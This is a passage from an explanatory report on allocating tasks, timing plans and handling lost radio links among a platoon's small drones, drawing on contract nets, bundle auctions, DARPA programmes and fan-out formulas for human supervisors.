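Bidders and managers can have different criteria. In Smith's example, the sensors choose the nearest processor to bid to, and the processors choose among the bids to get sensors spread well over the area. If nobody bids, Smith's manager can ask everyone to answer at once with "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". If all are busy, it is worth waiting, and if all are ineligible, the manager may have to loosen the conditions. A platoon leader who can't get a relay would want to know which of these reasons applies.

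A contract net does not look for the best total, and its result can depend heavily on the order of the announcements. Suppose the tablet announces the bridge first, then the road, then the relay, and each goes to the highest idle bidder. A wins the bridge with a bid of 8, and C wins the road with 2 against B's 1. B gets the relay for 3, and the total is 13, which is lower than the quick rule's total. If the tablet announces the road first, A wins it, and the total is 20 whichever task is announced next.

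### Bundles

An aircraft can often do several tasks in a row, such as taking water to one squad and batteries to the next. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, devised an auction for this with no auctioneer, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each aircraft keeps an ordered list of the tasks it means to do, its bundle. It also keeps a record of the highest bid it knows of for every task, and of who made it. The aircraft then repeat three steps:

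1. **Build.** An aircraft works out how much each remaining task would add to the score of its bundle. It adds the task with the largest gain, provided that this gain beats the highest bid it knows of. It goes on until the bundle is full or there is nothing left that it can win.
2. **Exchange.** Aircraft within radio range send each other their records. The higher bid for a task replaces the lower one, and time stamps keep old news from overwriting new.
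3. **Drop.** An aircraft that finds itself outbid drops that task and every task it added later. It had worked out the later gains on the assumption that it would be doing the lost task too, so they may no longer be right.

With the platoon's table and room for one task in each bundle, A and B both start with the bridge, bidding 8 and 7, and C starts with the relay at 6. After the aircraft exchange bids, B drops the bridge. It can't beat C's 6 for the relay, so it takes the road for 1. The total is 15. The aircraft reach the same plan as the quick rule, but by radio and without a central computer.

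Choi and colleagues proved that the total score is at least half of the best possible one, provided that the aircraft score the tasks from the same information and that the scores and the radio network stay the same while they bid. For the platoon, that guarantees at least 10, and the actual total is 15. If the aircraft have different information, they can still divide the tasks so that no two aircraft have the same task, but the guarantee no longer holds.

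The condition that causes the most trouble is diminishing gains, which requires that a task never become more valuable to an aircraft because of what is already in its bundle. Resupply can easily violate this condition. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points minus one for every 100 metres flown, and two squads are side by side 600 metres away. Either delivery alone earns 4 points. Once an aircraft is going to one squad, the second delivery adds almost no distance and earns nearly 10. The designer can change the score, for instance by making a delivery worth less the later it arrives, but then the score no longer measures flying distance.

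*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the bundle algorithm to divide observations among satellites. Its scores come from a detailed scheduling calculation and don't always diminish, so it adjusts the bids to make them diminish. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) first groups neighbouring tasks, then lets robots bid on the groups. Over 4,000 simulated cases, the grouping method reached a median of about 97% of the best result, compared with 81 to 84% for the original algorithm. The new method's inventors made this comparison, but even in their tests the original algorithm achieved far more than half of the best result.

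None of this helps with the relay, because the bundle algorithm has each aircraft score its own bundle, and the value of B's view of the bridge depends on what C is doing. The simplest remedy for the platoon is to assign the relay first and let the aircraft bid for the remaining tasks.

### What a bigger team costs

In a contract net with ten tasks and ten vehicles that all bid on every task, there are ten announcements, 100 bids and ten awards, or 120 messages in total. With 50 tasks and 50 vehicles, there are 2,600. Smith's conditions for bidding are partly meant to reduce this number, since a vehicle without the right sensor does not bid.

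Methods that take the best pair first have a different problem, which is that they need many calculations and rounds of agreement. In the standard version, every robot scores all the remaining tasks, the team agrees on a single winning pair, and the process repeats for the next task. With 50 tasks, this takes 50 rounds of agreement and 1,275 calculations per robot (50 + 49 + … + 1). *Threshold Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Operations* (2019) proposes a threshold that starts high and comes down step by step. The robots can allocate any task whose value clears the current threshold, so they don't have to find the very best pair each time.

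The bundle algorithm assigns many tasks at once, but the aircraft still have to pass messages across the team. If a message needs up to four hops to cross the team, assigning 50 tasks can take 200 rounds of exchange in the worst case. Longer bundles let an aircraft plan further ahead, but the right length also depends on how many messages get through. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) examines this relationship.

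Finding the best bundles exactly is much harder than finding the best single tasks. Ten tasks can form 1,023 different bundles, and 20 tasks can form more than a million, even ignoring the order of tasks within each bundle. The problem is NP-hard, which means that in the worst case, the computing time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the number of tasks. Scoring a bundle can also be slow, because an accurate score may require planning the whole route. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) therefore splits the job. The vehicles estimate their own costs, since they have the data on their own batteries and routes, and a central program chooses bundles that don't overlap. In the satellite study, computing time had become the limit, because waiting for the bidding to finish would have left no time to make the schedule.

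None of these drawbacks matters for a platoon with three aircraft. They start to matter somewhere in the tens of vehicles, when a person can also no longer check the result by eye.

### Adding soldiers to the table

A planner can also treat a soldier as an agent and give him his own row of scores. Suppose a corporal with binoculars could watch the road from a distant knoll, which the planner scores at 7. He can't see the bridge and has no relay. The best total is now 21, with A at the bridge, the corporal watching the road, C on the relay and B unassigned. This is one point more than the old plan, but it requires sending the corporal alone to an exposed position.

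The calculation is correct, but the scores measure how good the view is and don't include the danger to the corporal. If the planner subtracts two points for that danger, the corporal stays with his squad. But someone has to choose that number, and choosing two means deciding that a gain of three points would justify sending him. Excluding him altogether isn't always safer either, because when no aircraft can reach the road, keeping him back may leave the other 29 exposed to whatever comes along it.

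For this reason it makes sense to treat soldiers as agents with special limits. The planner could offer a soldier only the tasks the leader has made available to him. It could also apply a small penalty for each change to a soldier's task, to keep changes rare. Smith designed his protocol for computers, but it already includes a message that a soldier could use to refuse a task. A manager can award a task directly without taking bids, and the receiver can reject it and give a reason. If a soldier replies "can't, the knoll is mined," the planner should rule out that task for him and everyone else on foot.

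People can also edit the plan, as the operators in Chen and colleagues' study did when they dragged tasks from one robot to another. If the platoon leader insists on having A at the bridge, the best total drops from 20 to 15. He may have an excellent reason, but he should see that he is giving up nearly all of the view of the road, because a loss of 5 points would mean little to him.

A busy leader doesn't have time to edit individual assignments. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance* describes a disaster-response system in which people use a strategy language to limit which agents may go to which goals, and the software chooses within those limits as the emergency develops. In tests it outperformed both a well-trained team working by radio with a traditional command centre and a team with a different software assistant. It is hard to say how much of this came from the strategy language,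 because whole teams differ in many ways. The division of labour still seems right for a platoon, because a leader can decide before setting out that, for example, two aircraft will always stay on the crossing.

### A helicopter crew and its planner

The most detailed test of joint planning comes from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built a planner for a helicopter that carries troops into hostile territory behind three unarmed reconnaissance drones. One pilot flies the helicopter, while the pilot in command also has to plan for the drones, which photograph the ground ahead. *The MMP*, a short paper on the same planner, describes the research aim as reversing the ratio of operators to vehicles, so that one person handles several vehicles.

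Most designers decide in advance which jobs go to the person and which to the machine. Strenzke doubted that anyone can know the right division beforehand. He cited an experiment by Malasky and others on planning problems of the same general type, in which an algorithm beat people on one problem, tied with them on another and lost on three. He therefore let either the person or the machine take the next step, an approach called mixed initiative.

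Two copies of the planner run in the background. One treats the tasks the pilot has entered as fixed and fills in the rest of the plan, as a guess at what the pilot intends. If the completed plan contains a task the pilot hasn't entered, the assistant can suggest it. The other copy works from the mission order alone and can propose a complete plan of its own. The planner receives every instruction as a constraint. A constraint can require or forbid something, apply at a certain time or at any time, and either be absolute or carry a penalty if broken.

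The planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost, which in Strenzke's formula is

> cost = Σᵢ (*k* − *u*ᵢ) × *l*ᵢ × *c* + penalties

Here *l*ᵢ is the length of one leg of the helicopter's flight over hostile ground, *u*ᵢ is the number of drones that have scanned that leg, *c* is a weight per unit of distance and *k* is a constant. The penalties cover things like landing at a site that no drone has looked at. If *k* is 4 and *c* is 1, a five-kilometre leg adds 20 to the total when no drone has scanned it, 15 when one has and 5 when three have.

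This formula implies a view about risk, because the third scan of a leg is worth as much as the first and a scan of a route the helicopter isn't due to fly is worth nothing. So the planner tended to send as many drones as possible along the main route. The pilots mostly sent two along the main route and one along an alternative, in case the main route turned out to be dangerous.

The pilots' choice scored poorly on the planner's cost formula. The best plans built around their entries had an average cost of 4,542, compared with 9 for plans made without them. Strenzke didn't conclude that the pilots had planned badly. One explanation he offers is that they accepted higher costs to guard against failures and surprises, while the planner assumed that every action would succeed and nothing unforeseen would happen. This explanation is convincing, although the formula can't show how much of the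 gap it accounts for.

He tested the system in a simulator in May 2011 with eight German Army helicopter pilots. Each commanded one mission with the assistant and one without. The results were mixed:

- The drones' reconnaissance was no better with the assistant by any of three measures, including how long the helicopter flew over ground that no drone had photographed.
- Overall workload showed no significant difference. Time pressure, one of its six parts, fell from 13.7% to 8.3% of the scale.
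- Pilots knew better what each drone was doing, though they already knew this well without help.
- On a scale from −3 to +3, pilots rated suggestions of a single task at +1.7 for making sense. Complete plans got +0.3, and opinions on them varied widely.

Only four of the eight pilots gave a usable rating of the complete plans. All the missions with the assistant took place over southern Germany and all those without it over northern Germany, so terrain and mission details may explain some of the differences. Pilots also differed a lot in how much they trusted the software. Some turned down most suggestions, including helpful ones, while others accepted suggestions that made the plan worse.

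The trial gives modest support to software that alerts pilots when they have forgotten something, such as the landing site, and hardly any to software that produces a finished plan. This fits the pilots' account of their work. They said they planned around the critical decisions, such as which corridor or landing site to use, and software that produces a finished plan makes those decisions for them.

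### Who writes the scores

Strenzke also asked the eight pilots how much weight, from 0 to 100, each goal should have in planning for the drones. Scouting the main landing zone averaged 82, and opinions were fairly close. Scouting the route that the troops would take on foot averaged 57, with a standard deviation of 31, because some pilots thought it vital and others gave it little weight. Two pilots added the goal of keeping one drone in reserve and weighted it at nearly 100. Because the pilots disagreed this much about the safety of the troops they carry, an engineer can't simply look up the right weights.

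Smith warned in a footnote to his 1980 paper that using a single priority number means assuming that everyone agrees on what is important, and that one number can express importance at all.

Adding the scores together is one way to compare plans, but it can favor a plan that neglects a task. A plan that scores 10, 10 and 1 on three tasks beats one that scores 7, 7 and 6, although the first leaves the third task almost undone. A leader who needs all three tasks done would do better with a planner that makes the lowest score as high as possible.

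The software gives no weight to people its score leaves out. Suppose the strongest signal for the relay comes from a point directly above a farmhouse with a family inside. If the score measures only signal strength, the software will put C there, even though C's transmissions may draw fire and C may crash onto the roof. The order kept the aircraft away from the school, but nobody had thought of the farm. A penalty for flying over houses would help if the map shows the house, but a large enough gain in signal would still outweigh it, so only an absolute ban would rule that position out.

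Wrong scores can do as much damage as missing ones. If the software on C reports a score of 12 for the bridge when the true score is 2, the Hungarian method sends C to the bridge, A to the road and B to the relay. The plan's reported total is 22, but its true total is 12, less than the quick rule achieved with correct scores. This could easily happen in a fleet from several makers, where each vehicle scores itself and no one has checked that a 7 from one means the same as a 7 from another. The simplest protection is probably to reject scores outside the agreed range and to compare past scores with how well the vehicles performed.

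In Strenzke's simulator, an early version of his planner could order troops to march all the way to their target, which would have taken hours and made the helicopter pointless. Strenzke gave marching a very high penalty and forbade the troops to cross the front line on foot. That worked for the first transport of each mission. In two of the four missions, however, a second squad started and finished behind enemy lines, with no front line in between. The planner then sometimes failed to find a plan with a lower penalty in time and produced one in which the squad walked. Strenzke writes that for the machine "this was a correct plan", but the pilots saw a helicopter plan with no pick-up and no drop, and did not know why.

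He fixed the problem by limiting how far troops could march in one mission. He also considers a rule that makes the planner try the helicopter first, which he notes would have suited all four of his missions. The rule might be wrong when many squads are waiting for only one helicopter, because some would arrive sooner on foot.

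## Timing the plan and repairing it when events or radio links go wrong

Once C has the relay task, the planner still has to choose when C takes off, although the length of the flight and the time the platoon will be ready are uncertain. If C leaves too early, its battery may run out while soldiers are still in the open, and if it leaves too late, the platoon sets off without a view of the bridge.

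### Events, gaps and slack

A simple temporal network describes a plan as a set of events, with a shortest and a longest gap allowed between them. An event is a single moment, such as C's launch. For the crossing, the gaps in minutes are:

| From | To | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Platoon sets off | 8 | 12 |
| Platoon sets off | Last squad reaches the trees | 10 | 10 |
| C launches | C is in place | 4 | 6 |
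| C leaves its place | C lands | 4 | 6 |
| C launches | C lands | 0 | 25 |

C must also be in place before the platoon sets off, and stay there until the last squad reaches the trees.

Launching C at minute 0 works if everything goes quickly. The platoon sets off at minute 8 and reaches the trees at minute 18, and C lands at minute 22. But if the platoon sets off at minute 12, it reaches the trees at minute 22, and C may need six more minutes to fly back. C would have to stay in the air until minute 28, but its battery runs out at minute 25.

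Software finds this problem by adding up the gaps around a loop. C has to land within 25 minutes of its launch. In the slow case, the last squad reaches the trees 6 minutes before C lands, the platoon sets off 10 minutes before that, and C launches 12 minutes before that. The sum is 25 − 6 − 10 − 12 = −3, so C would have to launch three minutes before its own launch. A negative total always means the timings contradict each other. *Distributed Management of Flexible Times Schedules* (Smith, Gallagher and colleagues, 2007) describes a scheduler that looks for such loops whenever a gap changes, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

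If C launches at minute *L*, the plan is safe only when

> *L* + 6 ≤ earliest start, and latest start + 10 + 6 ≤ *L* + 25

C therefore has to launch at least six minutes before the platoon's earliest possible start and at most nine minutes before its latest. This works only if those two times are no more than three minutes apart. The platoon could start anywhere from minute 8 to minute 12, a four-minute range, so no launch time suits every possible start. If the leader holds the platoon until minute 9, the range is three minutes and C can launch at minute 3. C is then in place by minute 9 at the latest and lands by minute 28, just as its battery runs out.

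This plan has no slack, which is the amount of time an event can shift without breaking a limit. The platoon may set off without a relay if C launches a minute late, and C may come down a minute short of home if it launches a minute early.

The leader can regain some slack by having C launch on a warning instead of at a set time. He announces that the platoon will go in six minutes, and C launches at once. C lands at most 22 minutes later, which leaves three minutes for hesitation or a slow squad. But the leader has to know six minutes ahead that he is going.

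A plain temporal network can miss the original problem because it only tests whether some set of times fits all the gaps. Launching at minute 0 passes that test because the quick case works, but the planner can't choose the wind or the moment when the soldiers are ready. *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management* (Maheswaran and Szekely, 2008) mentions a version of the network that treats such gaps as uncertain. A reasonably fast algorithm can then find launch times that work however long things take. If none exist, the method doesn't show how likely the plan is to fail, which the leader would want to know here. If every start between minutes 8 and 12 is equally likely, launching at minute 0 fails one time in four with a four-minute flight home, and three times in four with a six-minute flight. Versions of the network that include probabilities can give this information,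 but Maheswaran and Szekely consider such versions too slow to use during a mission.

### Changing as little as possible

The scheduler that Smith and colleagues built keeps a range of acceptable times for every event and narrows the ranges as new information arrives. If C reaches its place after five minutes instead of six, the plan still holds, so the scheduler leaves it unchanged and sends no messages. It repairs the plan when it detects a contradiction or a possible improvement, changing as little as it can and notifying only the agents whose tasks depend on the change. If time remains, an agent can query the others about whether moving one of their tasks would help the team, and they calculate the effect before any agent commits to the move.

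The scheduler also has a "freeze window", a short period before a task starts during which it can't move that task. Smith and colleagues needed this because one part of the software might start a task while another part was still rescheduling it. A platoon has a similar problem, since a squad that has already stood up to run shouldn't hear that its start has moved by 40 seconds.

Small repairs also save computing time. In *Cost-Effective Military ISR via Small Multi-Sensor UAS* (German aerospace congress, 2025), Hemme, Halbig and Kormann measured how long their planner took to find a sequence of actions for one aircraft. Each further action multiplied the time by about 1.5, so a plan with ten more actions would take roughly 75 times as long. Their typical plan took about eight thousandths of a second, so a platoon with three aircraft has time to replan from scratch unless its plans are long.

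### DARPA's COORDINATORs programme

In the 2000s DARPA paid three teams to build software that would help units in the field adjust timed plans. AFCEA's *Software System Manages Schedules for Troops*, written before the hands-on tests, describes the idea. Each soldier or unit carries a program called a Coordinator that holds its part of the plan. If three units must act at the same time and one is late, its Coordinator contacts the other two and works out a new time. The soldiers then choose among the options instead of negotiating by radio.

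The designers expected to give the software more freedom later. It could then ask the soldier, wait for a better moment or decide alone, depending on its confidence, the decision's importance and urgency, and the soldier's usual response time. A Coordinator would not interrupt a unit while it was taking a bridge. Charlie Ortiz of SRI International, one of the three contractors, also wanted changes to people's schedules to be rare.

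The teams took very different approaches:

- **Temporal networks.** Smith and colleagues' scheduler, described above, belongs to this approach.
- **Markov decision processes.** Each agent listed situations it might soon be in and worked out the best action for each. It couldn't list them all, so it used a quick estimate for everything beyond the edge of its list.
- **Criticality metrics.** Maheswaran and Szekely's team at the University of Southern California had the agents pass around a few simple numbers showing how much the mission depended on each task.

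One of those numbers estimates the chance that the whole mission fails if a particular task fails. Suppose the mission fails without a view of the bridge, so the view gets a value of 1. The view needs both A's camera and a relay, so each of these also gets 1. If either B or C could act as the relay, each gets 0.5. When C's battery fails, B's value rises to 1. B can then recognise that the relay has become vital, even if B's part of the plan doesn't mention the bridge. The agents used these numbers to make only a few kinds of simple change, mostly dropping a task that no longer helped, adding one when idle, or switching to another way of doing the same job.

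An independent group tested the systems on 448 simulated missions with 25 to 100 agents. Every mission came with a starting schedule, which delays, failures and new tasks then upset. Maheswaran and Szekely set the best result on each mission to 100 and report these averages:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Criticality metrics | 98 |
| Temporal networks | 80 |
| Starting schedule plus random extra tasks | 77 |
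| Markov decision processes | 56 |
| Starting schedule, unchanged | 38 |

The score for random extra tasks is surprising. An idle agent picked a task at random and dropped it if a scheduled one came due. Maheswaran and Szekely think this worked because the agents acted often and could do little damage to the schedule, whereas the more ambitious systems considered larger changes but judged them with poor information. Their explanation seems fair, although it comes from the winning team. The ranking also depends on the kind of mission. The Markov team submitted some small missions in which its software could list every situation, and on those the software scored 88 while criticality metrics scored 24.

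### The field exercises

The next test of the software took place outdoors. *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, by Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, describes simulated disasters in which eight people in the field and two at a base repaired utilities and rescued the injured. Some jobs needed two people in the same place at the same time. A survey could reveal new damage or leave the surveyor "injured", and roads could turn out to be blocked. One team had only radios, and the other also had tablets running the software.

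In Rome, New York, the team with the software lost two of three scenarios. Maheswaran and colleagues realized that software which had won the simulated contest could not match a strategy that people worked out in an hour. The team could give the software little more than a list of sites to visit, so the researchers built a richer strategy language. Users could now split the team into groups, order the tasks for each group and set limits, such as rescuing two critically injured people at a site before doing anything else there. In Herndon, Virginia, the team using this version beat the radio team.

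Maheswaran and colleagues also simulated the Herndon scenarios with cruder scheduling software, in which repairers chose their next job at random and rescuers always went for the nearest deadline they could meet. This version outscored the radio team in two of the three scenarios. Good scheduling added 6 to 8% in those two and 25% in the third, where two people often had to meet to carry someone. Most of the advantage in the first two scenarios seems to come from a good human strategy that the tablets helped people follow. *Distributed Scheduling Agents for Disaster Response*, from SRI, likewise found that its system's field performance depended heavily on strong strategic guidance at the start.

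This supports the division of labour suggested earlier, in which the leader sets priorities beforehand and the software works within them. But the tablets in these exercises had mobile data and GPS, which an enemy would try to jam. Users also had no easy way to change the strategy once an exercise began, which Maheswaran and colleagues left for later work.

### Planning when nobody sees everything

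Scheduling software can repair a plan after a surprise, but ideally the plan would already say what each agent should do in every situation. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical description of that problem. It consists of:

- the *state*, meaning everything relevant about the situation, such as positions, batteries and which radio links work
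- the actions open to each agent
- the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and on what all the agents do
- what each agent observes, which is usually only part of the state
- a reward that the whole team shares

The solution is a set of rules, one for each agent, called a joint policy. Agent *i*'s rule πᵢ takes everything it has observed so far and gives its next action. The aim is to

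> choose π₁, …, πₙ to maximise the expected value of Σₜ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the set of actions the agents take, and R is the reward.

Suppose, for example, that A and B have each lost radio contact and make three decisions, one a minute. At each decision, an aircraft stays, moves to the relay point or goes home. Before the second and third decisions, it either sees C above the ridge or doesn't. There is therefore one possible history of what it has seen at the first decision, two at the second and four at the third. Its policy must choose one of three actions in each of these seven situations, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. Two aircraft have about 4.8 million pairs of policies. With five decisions, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs, and no computer could check them all.

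Some methods skip most of the pairs, but the problem remains extremely hard. In 2002 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues published a proof that even with two agents, no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty comes largely from each aircraft seeing only part of the situation. A's best move depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know what B has seen. If the aircraft could share everything instantly, one computer could plan for both.

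Maheswaran and Szekely list further obstacles. Somebody would have to store the whole policy, and all the agents would have to know the joint state in time to use it. Even then the policy would be out of date as soon as the leader added a task.

### Learning a policy

Multi-agent reinforcement learning avoids the search by learning a policy from practice. Each agent's policy is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns the agent's observations into an action. The agents run a task in simulation many thousands of times. After each batch, the training software adjusts the networks so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. During training, the software can often use data from the whole simulated world, which helps identify which agent's action earned the reward. In flight, each aircraft uses only its own observations.

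Training the network is slow, but it happens before the mission. Once trained, the network picks an action almost at once, so an aircraft doesn't need to wait for a planner or a radio message. An aircraft can also learn to cover for others without an instruction. After enough practice runs, B might move towards the relay point whenever it detects C turning for home.

Zelai Xu and colleagues tested learned policies in 2025 on simulated drones playing volleyball. Standard methods did poorly when the drones had to combine agile flying with team strategy. A policy that separated strategy from flying did better, winning 69.5% of its simulated three-against-three games against the strongest standard method. This supports a layered design over one network that does everything. The team also flew a policy trained only in simulation on real drones.

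Policies trained in simulation often transfer poorly to real use because they adapt to the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated radio always works 300 metres behind a ridge, B may learn to rely on it there. Designers can randomly vary the wind, radio range and sensor errors during training, but this only protects against problems they thought of. A policy trained with three aircraft may also fail when only two remain and the platoon needs it to adapt.

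Learned policies are also hard to explain. A temporal network can show that C launches at minute 3 because of its battery and the platoon's latest start. A neural network computes "launch now" from a long list of numbers, so the leader can't find the reason or correct one wrong assumption. If the reward didn't account for the school, the network may also have learned to fly over it. For a small unit, it makes sense to keep the times and bans in ordinary planning software and use learned policies for narrower jobs, such as holding a steady view in gusty wind.

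### How a split network divides a team

A radio network splits when some vehicles can still communicate with each other but not with the rest. Suppose two supply aircraft, A and B, serve two squads, one that needs water and one that needs batteries. A scores 9 for delivering the water and 5 for the batteries, while B scores 8 and 6. When the aircraft can exchange bids, as in the bundle algorithm, B receives A's higher bid for the water, so B takes the batteries.

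Now suppose a hill blocks the radio before the aircraft exchange bids. A has only its own bid of 9, and B has only its own bid of 8, so each correctly applies the rule to the bid it has and assigns itself the water. Both fly to the first squad, and the second squad gets nothing.

If the aircraft meet again on the way, they compare bids and B switches to the batteries, having wasted some time and charge. If they meet only after both have delivered the water, comparing bids no longer helps.

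Losing a relay is worse because it creates a new task and cuts the network at the same time. When C comes down, A behind the ridge and B over the road may lose contact with each other. Each then detects that the relay point is empty and may leave its post to fill it. If both go, they regain contact above the ridge, but the bridge and the road are left unwatched.

In a simulation by Hemme and colleagues, three aircraft finished a mission much faster when they could see which goals the others were pursuing. Each aircraft could leave a digital marker in a shared record showing its current goal, and the others then gave that goal less weight. With the markers, the mission, which ended with delivering medical supplies, took 78 seconds on average over 25 runs. Without them, the aircraft often chased the same goals, the mission took 146 seconds, and the distance flown nearly doubled. The experiment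 didn't test a split network, in which some aircraft see a marker and others don't.

The platoon can reduce the risk by agreeing who will take over each task before anyone loses contact. If the plan names B as the reserve relay, A stays at the bridge when C disappears. B might be lost too, so the plan should also say how long A waits before taking over as relay. A short wait may bring both aircraft to the relay position, while a long one leaves it empty in the meantime if B is lost. The leader should choose the waiting time, because he knows whether having two relays or none would be worse for his soldiers.

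### Return, hold or continue

Lost-link behaviour is what a vehicle is set to do when it loses radio contact. There are three basic choices, shown here for an unarmed aircraft:

| Setting | What the aircraft does | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home on a set route | The link is unlikely to come back soon | A brief dropout ends the task |
| Hold | Circles at a set point and waits | The link often drops for a few seconds | It uses up battery and may be waiting in a dangerous place |
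| Continue | Carries on with its task | The task needs no radio | Its orders may have changed |

Continuing without a radio link works well for a supply aircraft with a fixed drop point, as long as the squad hasn't moved. It works less well for A at the bridge, because the platoon won't see what A records until A comes back. Whether an armed vehicle may continue without a link is a question about who controls the weapon.

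An aircraft can also combine the settings. Aircraft A might circle for two minutes, then climb above the ridge to look for a signal, and go home if it finds none. Waiting uses up slack in the plan. If A has 14 minutes of battery left and needs up to 6 to get home, it can wait 8 minutes at most, and less if it has to climb first.

Everyone else in the team should know what the leader chooses. If B's software stores the rule that A will leave the bridge after two minutes of silence, it can plan for that without a message from A. Soldiers who know the rule can do the same. A mixed fleet would be much harder to predict if each maker chose its own lost-link setting.

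To return, a drone also has to know where it is. An enemy who jams the radio may jam GPS too, and a drone that navigates only by GPS then can't be relied on to get home.

### CODE and working together without a link

DARPA's CODE programme aimed at a more demanding form of "continue". CODE stands for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, meaning one where the enemy blocks radio or GPS. Before CODE, according to DARPA, an aircraft that lost contact with its operator went back to the last mission programmed into it. CODE aircraft instead keep the purpose of the mission and keep adjusting the plan together.

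DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes software that could fit existing aircraft and withstand limited bandwidth and broken links. The programme started in 2015 and was due to end in spring 2019. C4ISRNET's *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019) explains that the aircraft relayed one another's radio signals and helped one another navigate when they had no outside help. In the platoon example, B could pass on A's pictures and help A work out its position.

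The behaviour came from plays, the named patterns of action discussed earlier, so engineers could add new tactics fairly easily. The operator's link is separate from the links between aircraft, so a group that loses contact with its commander can still coordinate well if its members can reach one another. If the links between aircraft fail too, the group faces the split-network problem again.

DARPA reported that in the three-week 2018 tests, up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft operated with radio and GPS blocked for extended periods. A commander supervised them at first, and they continued without him when the link got worse. The final demonstration, in February 2019, had four runs. The real aircraft were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind, and the threats were simulated and scaled to match.

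The tests involved few real aircraft and do not establish how reliably a group adapts without its commander. DARPA's announcements of the two tests give no failure rate and no comparison with aircraft that only followed their stored plans. Slow aircraft also have more time to exchange messages before they have to act. C4ISRNET's suggestion that one crew could oversee dozens of vehicles goes well beyond what the tests showed. DARPA planned to give the software to the Navy's aviation command, which would make it available to the other services.

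### The V2U's ordering rule

Vehicles can also coordinate without radio by watching one another. Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly do this using coloured wings that mark each drone's place in a queue. According to The Straits Times, the first drone takes the most important task and the second takes the next. If the second sees the first fail, it takes over the first drone's task.

The rule is simple and needs no messages between the drones that a jammer could block, but it fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. Losing sight then has the same effect as losing a radio link. Suppose three supply aircraft use the same rule, with red assigned to the first squad, orange to the second and yellow to the third. If orange loses sight of red behind a cloud, it may respond as if red has failed and move up to the first squad. Yellow then moves up to the second, so the first squad gets two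 deliveries and the third gets none.

Reports about the V2U disagree on important points, and the ordering rule is one of the less certain ones. The Straits Times article gives no source for it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) attributes the account of the colours to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered drones. He said the colours helped the drones recognise one another and stay in formation, which is a weaker claim than saying they set an order of priority. He also described a group of seven, while Ukraine's military intelligence did not address whether the drones could work as a swarm.

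It is also unclear whether the drones depend on sight alone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis that found no parts for operator control. Long War Journal reports a mobile-data router and a SIM card that let a person steer the drone manually, and adds that the drones could presumably use mobile data or Wi-Fi to communicate with one another. Both descriptions may be right, because the Russians appear to have changed the design over time. If the drones have a data link, the colours may be only a backup for when jamming cuts it.

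## Setting how many vehicles one person supervises

Even when every radio link works, one soldier has to keep track of aircraft A, B and C while he crosses a field. Before the unit gives him more, someone has to decide how many he can supervise effectively. Researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it with a short formula.

### The fan-out formula

The basic formula uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person takes to restore acceptable performance, including working out what is wrong and deciding what to do. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, described how to measure fan-out.

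Suppose each aircraft manages 90 seconds alone and then needs 15 seconds of the soldier's time. Once he has dealt with A, he has 90 seconds before A needs him again, which is enough to deal with six others. Counting A, he can supervise seven:

> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90/15 + 1 = 7

In practice, a vehicle often needs help for a while before anyone starts to help it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula. A vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, or because he hasn't noticed the problem. Either way, the delay has the same effect as a longer interaction:

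> fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each interaction comes with 15 seconds of waiting, the soldier can supervise only 90/30 + 1 = 4 aircraft.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four identical aircraft that mostly flew themselves. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the estimated number one person could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't realise that an aircraft needed them, so faster controls would not have helped.

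Cummings and Mitchell treat even the lower figure as an upper limit. Seven aircraft would keep the soldier constantly busy, since seven 15-second interactions fill the 105-second cycle. They cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Five aircraft would keep the soldier busy 71% of the time and four would do so 57% of the time, so four is a sensible limit here even if no aircraft has to wait.

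The result also depends on what performance the leader will accept. If the leader accepts B filming an empty stretch of road for three minutes instead of 90 seconds, the basic formula gives 13 aircraft, even though neither the aircraft nor the soldier has improved. A buyer who hears that one person can supervise 13 vehicles should therefore ask what standard the maker used.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a new model that is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. The neglect-time formula is still useful to a platoon because a sergeant can measure its inputs with a stopwatch.

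### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages and treats each vehicle as independent, so it doesn't account for simultaneous alarms. When C's battery runs low, for instance, all three aircraft may need the soldier at once. If the soldier spends 15 seconds on each, the last one waits 30 seconds.

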